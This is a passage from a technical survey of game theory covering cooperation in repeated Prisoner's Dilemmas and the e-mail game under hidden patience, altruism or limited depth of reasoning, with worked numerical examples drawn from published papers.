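The difficulty comes when the partners are likely to leave together, for example because a shared project is ending. Let c be the probability that their exit times are the same; otherwise, their exit times are independent. If c is high, Ann suspects in her second-to-last round that Bob is in his too and will defect in the next round whatever she does. With these payoffs, the simple plan fails for every δ once c reaches 1/2.

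Salmi proved that the partners can still get close to full cooperation for any c below 1, as long as δ is close enough to 1. Each partner cooperates until their own exit is near, then starts choosing at random between cooperating and defecting. If Bob were about to leave, he would probably have defected by now, so each further round he cooperates makes Ann more confident that he is staying.

The numbers are easiest to follow in Salmi's variant with a single last round, which each player learns beforehand with probability 0.9, independently of the other. A player who knows it is called informed here. An informed Ann is willing to choose at random if there is a 1/3 chance that Bob will cooperate both in this round and in the next. Working backward from the last round gives the following plan, for games that last more than a few rounds:

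| Rounds still to come after this one | Chance that an informed player cooperates | Ann's confidence that Bob is uninformed, if he cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even though both players probably know when the game will end, they cooperate for certain until four rounds before the last. If each were informed with probability 0.99, they would start to randomize eight rounds before the last, and if that probability were 0.999, they would start twelve rounds before it. In a long game these rounds hardly matter. But if both were certain to be informed, and this were common knowledge, they would never cooperate.

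Neyman had found in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* (1999) that players can cooperate in a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even if they always know its length to within a fixed margin and almost always know it exactly. This small gap in common knowledge helps the players because it prevents the backward reasoning that would otherwise end cooperation, whereas a similar gap in the e-mail game prevented an attack that both generals wanted.

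Salmi suggests that an organization planning to break up a team should tell its members separately instead of announcing the plan to all of them together. Workers who are unsure what their colleagues know may keep helping one another for longer. The advice depends on workers being able to carry out delicate randomization near the end, although the general pattern of late defection resembles what experimenters see in games of known length.

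### Unknown altruism

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, applied the same kind of reasoning to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Each player's private information is her altruism w, the weight she puts on the other player's payoff when she adds it to her own.

With the payoffs used so far, beliefs would not matter. Cooperating costs Ann 1 and gives Bob 3 whatever he does, so she cooperates if w is at least 1/3. Beliefs matter when it costs more to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, as in one of Hashidate's examples:

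| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Ann defects** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating now costs Ann 1 and gives Bob 3 if he cooperates, but costs her 2 and gives him 2 if he defects. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability q, she cooperates when

q(3w − 1) + (1 − q)(2w − 2) ≥ 0,

or q ≥ 2(1−w)/(1+w). This is an f-belief condition with altruism in place of patience. A player with w = 1/3 has to be certain that the other will cooperate, one with w = 0.6 needs a probability of one half, and one with w = 1 needs none.

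Suppose altruism w is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 1, and both players know this. If everyone expects cooperation, every type is willing to cooperate, so a removal procedure like Maor and Solan's would remove nobody. If everyone expects defection, only a player with w exactly 1 would be willing to cooperate, which has probability zero. Universal cooperation and universal defection are therefore both equilibria. Hashidate presents this as evidence that private information about altruism can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination problem.

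The bad equilibrium is much less stable than the good one, however. If players expected a cooperation rate of 10%, 14% would want to cooperate. If they then expected 14%, 20% would, and the rate would keep rising towards 100%. As in a global game, a few extreme types can decide what everyone else does. If even 1% of players were altruistic enough to cooperate whatever they expected, full cooperation would be the only equilibrium.

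Hashidate does not require a common prior. Two players may each overestimate the other's altruism and so cooperate, even if both belong to a mostly selfish population. Such cooperation depends on beliefs that nobody has checked, so Hashidate also asks what happens when players distrust their own beliefs. A cautious player shifts probability towards less altruistic opponents, and shifts more the less confidence she has in her original estimate. In the example, she starts with a 64% chance that the other's altruism is above a benchmark of 0.43. Moderate caution lowers this to 57% and strong caution to 36%. Hashidate concludes that cooperation breaks down once this probability falls below one half.

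That conclusion does not follow from the players' best replies in this example. Its payoffs are 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. A player therefore gives up 5 by cooperating with a cooperator, but only 1 by cooperating with a defector. Under Hashidate's formula, a player who expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.57 needs an altruism of 0.49 to cooperate herself, but one who expects it with probability 0.3 needs only 0.28. Pessimism about the other player would therefore make her more willing to cooperate. Pessimism does discourage cooperation in the earlier example, where players mainly fear cooperating alone. There, a player who is certain the other will cooperate needs an altruism of 1/3, and one who thinks it only 70% likely needs 0.48.

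## How far cooperation survives small changes in beliefs, 2007 to 2025

Two results about nearly complete information start from common knowledge and change the players' beliefs slightly. They seem to conflict because they define a slight change differently. In one, tiny errors about each other's patience can stop players with discount factors of 0.4 from following grim trigger. In the other, patient players all have a discount factor of 2/3, and if both players are very likely to be patient, they can nearly always cooperate, whatever else they have learned.

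A small change in beliefs can make cooperation inevitable or impossible if "small" means that beliefs barely change up to some high order, however much they change at higher orders. If "small" instead means that the facts are still common p-belief for some p close to 1, most cooperation survives.

### Beliefs that agree up to a high order

If it is common knowledge that the two investors' project has quality θ = 0.4, they may both invest or both stay out. Each invests only if she thinks the other will stay out with probability at most 0.4.

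Now suppose that θ is either 0.4 or −0.4 and that one player learns which. The players' computers exchange messages as in the e-mail game, starting only if θ is 0.4, but half of all messages get lost. A player whose message gets no reply thinks it 2/3 likely that the message never arrived. As with the generals, doubt then spreads from the case where θ is −0.4. Every player with an unanswered message expects the other to stay out with probability at least 2/3, so nobody ever invests.

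Changing −0.4 to 1.2 reverses the outcome. The informed player invests at 1.2 whatever the other does, and a player who has heard nothing also invests. Every player with an unanswered message then expects the other to stay out with probability at most 1/3, so everyone invests. After a hundred messages, players in both versions have a hundred orders of knowledge that θ is 0.4, but they must stay out in the first version and invest in the second.

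Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007) showed that, in almost any game, small changes in beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. The theorem applies to games with finitely many actions and assumes "richness": for each action, there are possible payoffs that would make it the best choice whatever the others do. For any type from a finite model, any action that is rationalizable for that type, and any number n, there is another type with almost the same first n orders of belief for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one if the new type's beliefs also change slightly.

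Economists often choose among rationalizable outcomes with a *refinement*, such as a rule that selects only certain equilibria. Suppose a researcher has measured the players' beliefs very precisely, but only up to order n, and two actions are rationalizable in her model. Her measurements fit some players who must take the first action and others who must take the second, so a refinement that picks either action will be wrong about some of them. Only predictions that hold for every rationalizable action avoid this problem, and they don't require a refinement.

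Weinstein and Yildiz argue for ignoring the highest orders of belief because a researcher can observe only finitely many orders, and the players have probably worked out only some of theirs. This way of measuring closeness between beliefs also fits standard models such as global games, where beliefs at each order approach those under common knowledge as the errors shrink.

However, it does not account for how likely a situation was beforehand. In both e-mail examples, θ had only an even chance of being 0.4. Kajii and Morris require the original payoffs to be almost certain from the start. Under that requirement, there is a nearby game that forces both players to stay out, but none that forces them to invest.

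Public news has a similar effect in a global game. Weinstein and Yildiz cite an example by Morris and Shin in which a public report about θ becomes more precise as the private errors shrink, though more slowly. In the limit, the players invest when θ is above about 0.95 if the report is 0, and when θ is above about 0.05 if the report is 1. Their own signals are far more precise than the report, but the report still helps them predict each other. A project with a θ of 0.6 can therefore fail or succeed depending on the report. But as the report becomes more precise, θ becomes extremely unlikely to be that far from it.

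### Making cooperation or defection inevitable

The same idea applies to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a discount factor of 1/2 and choose between grim trigger and always defecting. If this is common knowledge, either choice is rationalizable.

In one series of players, Bob 0 has unusual payoffs and enjoys cooperating so much that he follows grim trigger whatever Ann does. Ann 1 has the usual payoffs and is certain that she faces Bob 0, so she follows grim trigger too, which brings her 6 instead of 5. Bob 2 has the usual payoffs and is certain that he faces Ann 1, so he does too, and so on up to Ann 101. Grim trigger is her only rationalizable choice, even though she is certain that both players have the usual payoffs and patience, certain that Bob is certain of it, and so on for a hundred orders.

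If Bob 0 is instead impatient, with a discount factor of 1/4, he always defects, so Ann 1 defects, and so on up to Ann 101. The two versions of Ann 101 have the same first hundred orders of belief about payoffs and patience.

With only two choices, each player in the series strictly prefers one of them. In the full game, two plans can tie, for example if they differ only after events the player thinks impossible. The proof breaks these ties by having each player assign a small probability to circumstances in which the intended plan is strictly better.

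*Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2013) extended the theorem to games without a last round. Such games have uncountably many plans, so the original proof does not apply. With discounting, however, rounds far in the future hardly affect total payoffs. One can therefore fix what happens after some distant round and apply the theorem for finite games to the rounds before it.

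For any equilibrium of the repeated game, there are players whose beliefs, up to any chosen order, are close to the original ones and for whom the equilibrium plan is the only rationalizable one. These players are also nearly certain that play will follow the plan. If they are patient enough, almost any average payoffs above 1 per round for each player can arise in this way. Ann and Bob might have to end up with about 2.9 each, 1.1 each, or 1.2 for her and 3.5 for him. The result still holds if their discount factor is common knowledge and they are unsure only about the payoffs within a round, but the plan is then the only rationalizable one up to a distant round instead of for ever.

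So an economist who expects patient players to reach the most cooperative equilibrium, or to play safe and defect, cannot defend that prediction by measuring more orders of belief.

The theorem for equilibria is more convincing than the one for rationalizable plans in general. The earlier version, *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games* (2009), illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice, in which tit-for-tat is rationalizable. Suppose Ann expects Bob to defect first and then copy her. With the payoffs used throughout, cooperating in round one and defecting in round two earns her 0 + 4 without discounting, compared with 1 + 1 if she defects twice. A small change in beliefs can make tit-for-tat the only rationalizable plan for both players, so that they cooperate twice.

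But each player expects the other to defect in the first round. When the other cooperates instead, each concludes that the payoffs differ from what they thought and that cooperating is now best. This surprise leads both to misjudge the payoffs, so they cooperate in the last round of what really is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorem's result for equilibria does not depend on such surprises.

The argument still needs somebody like Bob 0 at the end of the series, and it fails if an analyst can rule him out at every order of belief. Penta (2013) considers richness unnecessarily demanding in many settings because it gives up all common knowledge about payoffs. The paper studies what remains true when some of that knowledge is kept. Weinstein and Yildiz admit that the types they construct are complicated and hard to relate to economic quantities. The theorem shows that a prediction depends on assumptions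 about very high orders of belief, but not that people with the beliefs that overturn it are common.

### What a common prior rules out

Ann 101 is certain that she faces Bob 100, but Bob 100 is certain that he faces Ann 99. No common prior could produce both beliefs, yet requiring one would not exclude similar series, because *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman 2003) proves that a common prior hardly restricts finitely many orders of belief. Weinstein and Yildiz can always choose their types from a finite model with a common prior.

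In Lipman's example, Ann owns an asset that is worth either 1 or 2. Ann thinks the probability that it is worth 1 is 2/3, Bob thinks it is 1/3, and these beliefs are common knowledge. Ann expects the asset to be worth 4/3 and Bob expects 5/3, so both expect to gain if Bob buys it for 1.5. With a common prior, it could never be common knowledge that both expect to gain from such a trade.

Lipman replaces the difference of opinion with a difference in information. To match the first two orders of belief, make four copies of each value, called low 1 to low 4 and high 1 to high 4, and let all eight states be equally likely. Neither player can tell apart the states within one of their own groups:

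| | Group | Group | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | low 1, low 2, high 1 | low 3, low 4, high 2 | high 3, high 4 |
| **Bob** | low 1, high 1, high 2 | low 2, high 3, high 4 | low 3, low 4 |

In state low 1, Ann assigns probability 2/3 to a low value and Bob assigns it 1/3. Each also knows the other's probability, since it is the same in every group the other might be in. The match fails at the third order because Ann considers state low 2 possible, and in that state Bob thinks she has probably learned that the value is high. Doubling the number of copies adds another order, so matching ten orders takes 2,048 states.

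The construction works for any finite model in which it is common knowledge that no player rules out something another thinks possible. Maor and Solan's optimistic players, who each believed the other was at least as patient as they were, violate this condition. But if they assigned a probability of one in a million to each combination they rule out, some common prior would match their beliefs up to the thousandth order.

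In his first draft, *Approximately Common Priors* (1995), Lipman wrote that giving up the common prior is almost the same as replacing common knowledge with a high but finite level of mutual knowledge. It is therefore hard to reject a common prior using evidence of what people believe about each other's beliefs, but a common prior also tells us little about those beliefs. It becomes useful when we know how likely events were beforehand. For instance, Kajii and Morris's bound guarantees that a likely event is usually common p-belief for p below one half. This limits how often players have troublesome beliefs, but it doesn't help an analyst who knows only the first hundred orders of Ann and Bob's current beliefs.

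Lipman also warns that matching beliefs to a high order does not keep behaviour similar. That takes a stricter measure of closeness.

### Distances between information structures

Monderer and Samet proposed a measure of how close two information structures are in 1996, and Kajii and Morris proposed another in 1998. Under each measure, two structures are close exactly when they give nearly the same payoffs in ε-equilibria, across all games with bounded payoffs. Both measures assume a common prior and use common p-belief, but they describe information differently.

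Monderer and Samet keep the states and their probabilities fixed and change what the players can tell apart. In a given state, Ann considers one set of states possible before the change and another after it. Her information is nearly the same if at most a share ε of each set's probability lies outside the other set. The two information structures are within ε of each other if, with probability at least 1 − ε, every player's information is nearly the same and this is common (1−ε)-belief.

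Kajii and Morris instead keep a fixed list of types and change the common prior. Two priors are within ε if they assign nearly the same probability to every event and if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it is common (1−ε)-belief that each player's type has nearly the same beliefs under both. This measure requires knowing which type in one structure corresponds to which type in the other. They suspected that the two measures would agree if the types were labelled correctly, but they could not prove it.

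Kambhampati (2025) supplied the proof in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge*. The proof gives two types the same label if the sets of states they cannot rule out share more than half of each set. Each set has at most one such match, because two sets that don't overlap cannot each contain more than half of it. With these labels, structures within ε by Monderer and Samet's measure are also within ε by Kajii and Morris's. In the other direction, the distance can grow by at most a factor of the number of players plus one, which is three for Ann and Bob. Both results hold for ε below one half.

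In the e-mail game, suppose one message in a hundred gets lost, and compare two exchanges with the case where both generals see whether the enemy is weak. If the computers send at most one message, the distance from that case in Kambhampati's version of Monderer and Samet's measure is 0.01, and the generals can attack a weak enemy 99% of the time. If the exchange is unlimited, the distance is 0.5. Against a weak enemy, each general then knows almost exactly how many messages the computers have sent, which is very different information from knowing only that the enemy is weak. The two information structures are therefore close only when the enemy is strong, which is half of the time.

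The measures cannot do without ε-equilibrium. Kambhampati notes that if players have to optimize exactly, no two different information structures count as close.

### Almost complete information about patience

Maor and Solan asked whether common p-belief can support cooperation between players with hidden discount factors. They wanted every type either to follow grim trigger or to always defect, and the players to cooperate almost whenever they would under common knowledge. Whether this is possible depends on whether information has to be almost complete in most states or in all of them.

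Suppose first that the true discount factors are almost common knowledge in most states, meaning that they are common (1−ε)-belief with probability at least 1 − δ. If there are only finitely many possible pairs of discount factors, a theorem of Monderer and Samet gives an approximate equilibrium that matches the most cooperative one under common knowledge with probability at least (1−2ε)(1−δ). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.93. The equilibrium is only approximate because a player might gain up to about 4Mε by deviating, where M is the largest total payoff anyone can get. If the highest discount factor is 3/4, M is 16 and the possible gain is 0.64. The theorem also does not specify what players do in the remaining states.

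For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Maor and Solan found a plan that covers every state and has a smaller error. Players use the same removal procedure as before, but the required probability is (1−2ε)f instead of f. No player can gain more than 2ε, or 0.02, by deviating. The probability that both players are patient but fail to cooperate is below δ.

The small tolerance is needed for players who are only just patient enough to cooperate. With a discount factor of exactly 1/3, Ann has to be certain that Bob will cooperate. If she is only 99% sure, she loses 0.01 by following grim trigger. If the possible discount factors are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the tolerance is unnecessary, because no patient type has to be more than 50% sure that the other player will cooperate.

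In games with more than two actions, there may be no approximate equilibrium in which every type either follows grim trigger or always defects, even if information is almost complete in most states. This can happen because of rare states in which information is far from complete. For example, an impatient Ann may think that Bob probably takes her for patient and will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma she would defect, but in Maor and Solan's game she may prefer a third action that exploits him. Such states hardly affect the average, but conditions (b) and (c) apply to every state, however unlikely.

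Maor and Solan therefore require that in every state, each player (1−ε)-believes that some pair of discount factors is common (1−ε)-belief. A single rule then works in larger games too. Each player follows grim trigger if they (1−ε)-believe that it is common (1−ε)-belief that both players are patient, and otherwise always defects. A player's maximum gain from deviating is roughly proportional to ε, and the players need no common prior. If they have one, and there are at most countably many pairs of discount factors, the probability that both are patient but fail to cooperate is below 3ε.

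Knowing the other player's discount factor to within 0.01 satisfies neither requirement. If every value in the range is equally likely, a player assigns probability zero to any exact value, so the true pair is never common p-belief. Maor and Solan note that many patient types still don't cooperate even if players may pass up a small enough gain. Measuring the other player's patience accurately is therefore a poor substitute for being nearly certain which of a few values it takes.

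### New doubts in every round

In the models so far, each player's hidden patience stays the same throughout the game. Players can also receive new private information in each round, for instance when a firm suddenly has a chance to make a large profit by cheating. Chassang and Takahashi (2011) study small shocks of this kind, independent from one round to the next, in *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games*.

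In the leading example, Ann has a small chance in each round of being so strongly tempted that she will defect whatever Bob does. She knows when this happens, but Bob gets only a noisy signal of it. Bob may defect to protect himself if his signal is worrying, and Ann may defect too if she thinks he has seen such a signal. The doubt can spread in this way within a single round, as it did between the generals.

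Here, an equilibrium is robust if, for every series of sufficiently small shocks, the game with those shocks has an equilibrium in which players almost always make the same moves as in the original after every history. Adding the value of all later play to a round's payoffs turns that round into a one-shot game. The equilibrium is robust exactly when its prescribed moves are robust in each of these one-shot games by a uniform margin. In two-player games with two actions, if the players' plans have finitely many internal states, the prescribed moves must be strictly risk-dominant in each one-shot game.

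For grim trigger, this again means a discount factor above 1/2 instead of 1/3. A plan that Chassang and Takahashi call selective punishment does better. If Bob defects alone, he has to cooperate in the next round while Ann defects, and then both return to cooperation. If he refuses, his punishment continues. If both defect at once when they should be cooperating, they defect for ever. (In general a lottery decides how long the punishment lasts, but here one round is enough.)

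Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.4 and are supposed to cooperate. Ann's total payoffs, including later rounds, are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger: Ann cooperates** | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| **Grim trigger: Ann defects** | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| **Selective punishment: Ann cooperates** | 5.00 | 2.40 |
| **Selective punishment: Ann defects** | 4.80 | 1.67 |

Under grim trigger, Ann gains 0.33 by cooperating with a cooperator but loses 1 by cooperating with a defector, so moderate doubt that Bob will cooperate is enough to make her defect. Under selective punishment, she does better by cooperating, whatever he does. If he defects, she gets 0 in this round but 4 in the next, while he makes amends. Grim trigger punishes the victim along with the offender, which gives Ann a reason to defect first. With these payoffs, selective punishment is robust for every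 discount factor above 1/3.

A lone cooperator's payoff affects how much patience grim trigger requires when there are shocks, but not under common knowledge. Chassang and Takahashi imagine two firms in a joint venture that come to depend on each other more. Suppose this lowers a lone defector's payoff from 4 to 3.8 and a lone cooperator's from 0 to −1. Under common knowledge, the patience needed for grim trigger falls from 0.33 to 0.29, because leaving the venture is less attractive. With shocks, it rises from 0.50 to 0.58, because each firm now loses more if the other leaves first.

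Selective punishment requires an offender to cooperate while the other player defects, and he will accept this only if later cooperation makes up for it. Later cooperation cannot do so if the lone cooperator's payoff is too low, for example −2 with a discount factor of 0.4. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium under common knowledge in this example, but Chassang and Takahashi proved that in such cases the only robust equilibrium is to defect in every round. If an offender would accept the punishment and mutual cooperation is possible under common knowledge, nearly all equilibrium payoffs can be robust.

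The result depends on shocks being temporary or past shocks quickly becoming public. If Bob defected because of a temporary temptation, he is willing to make amends in the next round. But if his discount factor is permanently 1/4, he prefers to keep defecting, and Ann never gets the payoff of 4 that was supposed to make cooperating safe for her.

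## Players who reason only a few steps, in theory and in the laboratory, 2002 to 2026

Most of the problems so far have come from the far end of the chain of beliefs. Ann 101, the last player in Weinstein and Yildiz's series, must either follow grim trigger or defect, depending on what someone a hundred steps away would do. She can work this out only if she reasons through all hundred steps and trusts every player along the way to have done the same, so people who stop after two or three steps would never discover it.

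A player's *depth of reasoning* is the number of steps of "he thinks that I think" that she can carry out. Limiting this depth can restore cooperation that unlimited reasoning destroys, but the outcome then depends on what players expect from people who do not reason at all.

### Levels of reasoning

To explain why real generals might attack after a long exchange of messages, Strzalecki built on two models that experimenters already used. In both, a level-0 player acts in some fixed way without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to level 0, and players at each higher level choose a best reply to what they expect from the levels below. In the *level-k* model, a player is certain that the other is exactly one level below him, while in the *cognitive hierarchy* model, he thinks the other may be at any lower level, with probabilities proportional to how common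 those levels are.

Each player in these models believes that the other reasons fewer steps than he does. A player who can take only three steps cannot work out what someone who takes five would do, so he has to treat that person as someone who takes fewer than three. Each level's choice therefore depends only on the levels below it, and one can find the choices level by level from the bottom, without the circularity of an equilibrium, where each player's choice depends on the other's.

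In a version of the e-mail game, a general who attacks alone loses 2 and therefore needs the other to attack with probability at least 2/3. Level-0 generals always attack. A level-1 general expects the other to attack regardless, so Ann holds back only if the enemy is strong, and Bob only if he has received no message.

Suppose a level-2 Ann's computer has sent one message and had no reply. The message probably failed, in which case a level-1 Bob holds back, but a level-0 Bob attacks anyway. In the level-k model Ann is certain that Bob is at level 1, so she thinks he will attack with probability just below one half, and she holds back. A level-3 Bob who has received one message then holds back too, and the number of messages needed rises with the level. At level 100, Ann attacks only once her computer has sent 51 messages, and Bob only once he has received 50. Every general attacks after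 enough messages, but no single number is enough for all levels.

### Enough messages for everyone

The cognitive hierarchy model gives a different answer. Suppose one message in ten gets lost, and 20% of generals are at level 0, 30% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 25% higher up. A level-2 Ann considers only levels 0 and 1, so she thinks Bob is at level 0 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After one message without a reply, Ann's beliefs and choices are:

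| Ann's level | Probability that Bob is at level 0 | Probability that Bob attacks | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | attack |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.68 | attack |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.61 | hold back |
| Very high | about 0.20 | 0.58 | hold back |

From level 3 upward, Ann holds back until she gets a reply. But Bob attacks at every level once he has received a message. Even a very sophisticated Bob thinks there is at most a 25% chance that Ann is at level 3 or above, and a 53% chance that she is still waiting for her first reply, so he sees at most a 13% chance that she will hold back. Once Ann has had a reply, she can count on Bob to attack, so she attacks as well. Two messages from her computer are enough for generals of every level to attack, including level 1,000.

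Strzalecki proved that some finite number of messages is always enough if sophisticated players do not concentrate their beliefs on the levels just below their own. More precisely, every infinite list of rising levels must contain a level whose players all assign a probability of less than (2−ε)/3, or 0.63 in the example, to the other player being at or above the previous level on the list. This probability shrinks towards zero as the levels rise in the cognitive hierarchy model, but it can stay at 1 in the level-k model.

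The proof starts from the assumption that no number of messages is enough. Then for every n, some types of Bob hold back after n messages, and the lowest level at which this happens rises with n. A Bob at exactly that level thinks Ann will hold back only if his last confirmation failed and she is above the corresponding level for n − 1 messages. The first has probability 1/(2−ε) and, by the condition, the second has probability below (2−ε)/3 for some n. The product is below one third, so this Bob expects Ann to attack with probability above two thirds. He would therefore attack, which contradicts the assumption that he holds back.

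This result still holds if a few generals can reason without limit. Let δ be their share of the population, and suppose they know it. Once there have been enough messages for all the other generals to attack, an unbounded general who attacks expects a payoff of at least (1−δ) − 2δ = 1 − 3δ, even if every other unbounded general holds back. This is positive whenever δ is below one third. If a quarter of generals are unbounded, his expected payoff is at least 0.25. Raising a general's level of reasoning without changing his beliefs about the others therefore does not change what he does.

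### Starting from the bottom

The argument assumed that level-0 generals attack. If they always hold back, so does everyone else. If they toss a fair coin, a common assumption in this literature, a level-1 general expects the other to attack with probability one half, but he needs a probability of two thirds to attack himself. He holds back, and so do all the levels above him. Strzalecki shows that the result still holds if level 0 attacks with probability above two thirds, or if it holds back up to some number of messages and attacks beyond it.

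A coin toss can also be enough to start an attack if a lone attacker loses less. Suppose one message in ten is lost and a lone attacker loses 0.95. Generals who reason without limit never attack, but a level-1 general who expects the other to toss a coin gains 0.5 − 0.475 = 0.025 on average by attacking a weak enemy.

The choice of a starting point is hard to defend from theory alone. *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (2026) notes that if level 0 may do anything, level 1 can choose any action that is a best reply to something, which includes every rationalizable action. Assuming limited reasoning therefore moves the problem from the end of the chain to its beginning. Strzalecki makes the same point about designers of auctions and other rules, who can worry less about very high-order beliefs but have to worry more about participants who hardly think.

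When players' patience is hidden, the models also change how much accurate information helps cooperation. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a discount factor of 0.4 and each knows the other's to within 0.01. Let level 0 be a player who follows grim trigger whenever his discount factor is at least 1/3. In the level-k model, each further level carries out one more pass of Maor and Solan's removal procedure. The cutoff for cooperation is 0.396 after nine passes and 0.401 after ten, so Ann and Bob cooperate if they reason at most nine steps. If they know each other's discount factors only to within 0.1, the cutoff passes 0.4 at the second step, and they cooperate only if they reason at most one step. Better information only slows the rise in the cutoff, but that may be enough to sustain cooperation between people who reason only a few steps.

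### Losing count

Dulleck (2002) limits reasoning differently in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*. Players do not carry out every step of the induction, for instance because they do not keep an exact count of the messages.

Suppose one message in ten gets lost, and Ann counts the messages she receives while Bob notices only whether he has received any. Bob attacks whenever he has received a message. If Ann has had no reply, she thinks Bob has probably heard nothing, so she holds back. If she has had one, she knows that Bob has heard from her, so she attacks. Once Bob has received a message, he expects Ann to attack with probability 0.9, the chance that his first confirmation arrived, which is well above two thirds. They attack a weak enemy together 81% of the time. This would fail if Bob could count, because after exactly one message he would suspect that his confirmation had been lost.

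Dulleck works out which ways of grouping the messages preserve Rubinstein's conclusion. The induction works only if, at every count, a player thinks the other is more likely than not to be one step behind. A coarse group contains many counts, so a player assigns little probability to the lowest one, and this condition can fail. In Dulleck's versions of the game, the players' expected payoffs in the best equilibrium also change gradually as messages become less reliable, instead of dropping at once.

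### How well the players know each other's rationality

Rubinstein's generals are rational, and each also takes it for granted that the other is rational, that the other takes this for granted, and so on. In *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, Takamiya and Tanaka (2006) cut this chain of beliefs about rationality short without changing the game. A player in their model is rational if the whole plan he chooses before the exchange is a best reply to his beliefs.

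Suppose both generals are rational, but neither knows this about the other. Bob will not attack if he has heard nothing. Ann doesn't know this, so she may attack as soon as she learns that the enemy is weak, and one delivered message can be enough. If each also knows that the other is rational, Ann can predict that Bob will hold back when he has heard nothing. She waits for a reply, so the generals need two delivered messages.

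Rational generals can attack together only if their mutual knowledge of the payoffs is of a higher order than their mutual knowledge of each other's rationality. Each delivered message adds one order to their mutual knowledge of the payoffs. If their mutual knowledge of rationality stops at order three, they need at least four deliveries. If their rationality is common knowledge, no number of deliveries is enough, as Rubinstein found. Takamiya and Tanaka also showed that the condition is sufficient for some combinations of beliefs, but not all.

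The same kind of count applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Because players can revise their beliefs as they watch each other, the count uses *strong belief* in rationality, which means that Ann keeps believing Bob is rational as long as some rational plan could explain what he has done. At the second order, she also keeps believing, as long as his play allows it, that he strongly believes in her rationality.

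A rational Bob defects in the last round, whatever has happened before. If Ann strongly believes in his rationality, she expects this whatever she does, so she defects in the last two rounds. Each further order of belief adds one more round of defection at the end. If the players may hold a wide enough range of beliefs, this is the only restriction on their play. With one order of strong belief on each side and ten rounds to play, both defect in the last two rounds, but any sequence of moves is possible in the first eight.

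A player has reason to cooperate in the early rounds if she expects a defection to end the cooperation. With the payoffs used throughout, Ann gains 1 now by defecting, but if Bob then stops cooperating, she gets 1 instead of 3 in the next round. If she expects him to forgive her, she defects. Either response can be rational for Bob, since forgiving can be his best choice if he thinks it will bring her back to cooperation. To rule out all cooperation in ten rounds, both players need nine orders of strong belief.

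### Common belief for people with limited depth

In the models with levels, the limit on a player's depth of reasoning applies to everything he thinks about. But Kets (2012), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues that some very high-order beliefs are easy to hold. Two people who look at each other across a table easily believe that they have eye contact, that the other believes it, that the other believes that they believe it, and so on.

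To model this, Kets gives each player a coarse view of the other's types. Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a good whose value may be high or low. Ann can have a belief about the value and about what Bob thinks the value is. But she does not distinguish between types of Bob that differ only in what they think she believes about the value, so she has no third-order belief.

Eye contact is different because whenever both people believe they have it, both also believe that both believe it. The longer statement is therefore true in the same states as the shorter one, and Ann can reason about the shorter one. A player of limited depth can hold a high-order belief if and only if it corresponds in this way to an event of low enough order.

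This means that the two descriptions of common belief, as a chain of beliefs and as a self-supporting event, are no longer equivalent, as they were in Monderer and Samet's theorem. In one of Kets's examples, a public event such as an announcement gives both players common belief that a value is not low. Yet neither can form the belief "both of us believe that both of us believe it" on its own, because that statement also covers cases without an announcement, in which a player believes the fact privately and can't tell how far the other's beliefs go. An unlimited reasoner can use a self-supporting event as a convenient summary of the chain, but Ann may be unable to have the beliefs without one.

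### A little naivety leaves both outcomes open

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem implies that players with several rationalizable actions are exceptional, because a slight change in their beliefs can leave them with only one. Heifetz and Kets (2013), in *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté*, found that this result requires common belief that everyone can reason through unlimited steps.

In a version of the two-investor example, the project's quality θ is either 2 or −1, and Ann has depth 1. She has beliefs about θ but none about what Bob believes, so she cannot rule out either choice by him. If she thinks the two values are equally likely, investing is worth 0.5 to her when Bob invests and −0.5 when he stays out. Both of her actions are rationalizable, and they remain so if her probabilities change a little.

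Now suppose that Bob has depth 2, also thinks the two values about equally likely, and believes that he faces this Ann. He cannot predict what she will do, so both of his actions remain open too. The same is true of another player who believes that she faces this Bob. Both actions remain open throughout this series because its first player has two sensible actions, whereas Weinstein and Yildiz start with a player who has only one, which leaves each later player with only one as well.

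Heifetz and Kets proved that in a typical game of the kind van Damme and Carlsson studied, some players have several rationalizable actions even though their own depth of reasoning is infinite and they have almost common belief that everyone's is. The same holds for players with similar beliefs. They also proved that in the global game with noisy signals, if the noise is small enough, both actions can be rationalizable even for a player whose signal almost makes one of them the best choice regardless of what the other player does.

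Strzalecki gets a definite prediction for his generals because he specifies what level 0 does. Heifetz and Kets let the shallowest players do anything, so their model recovers both outcomes of the game with common knowledge. In their model, limited depth makes cooperation possible again but does not guarantee it.

### Equilibria that finite reasoners cannot use

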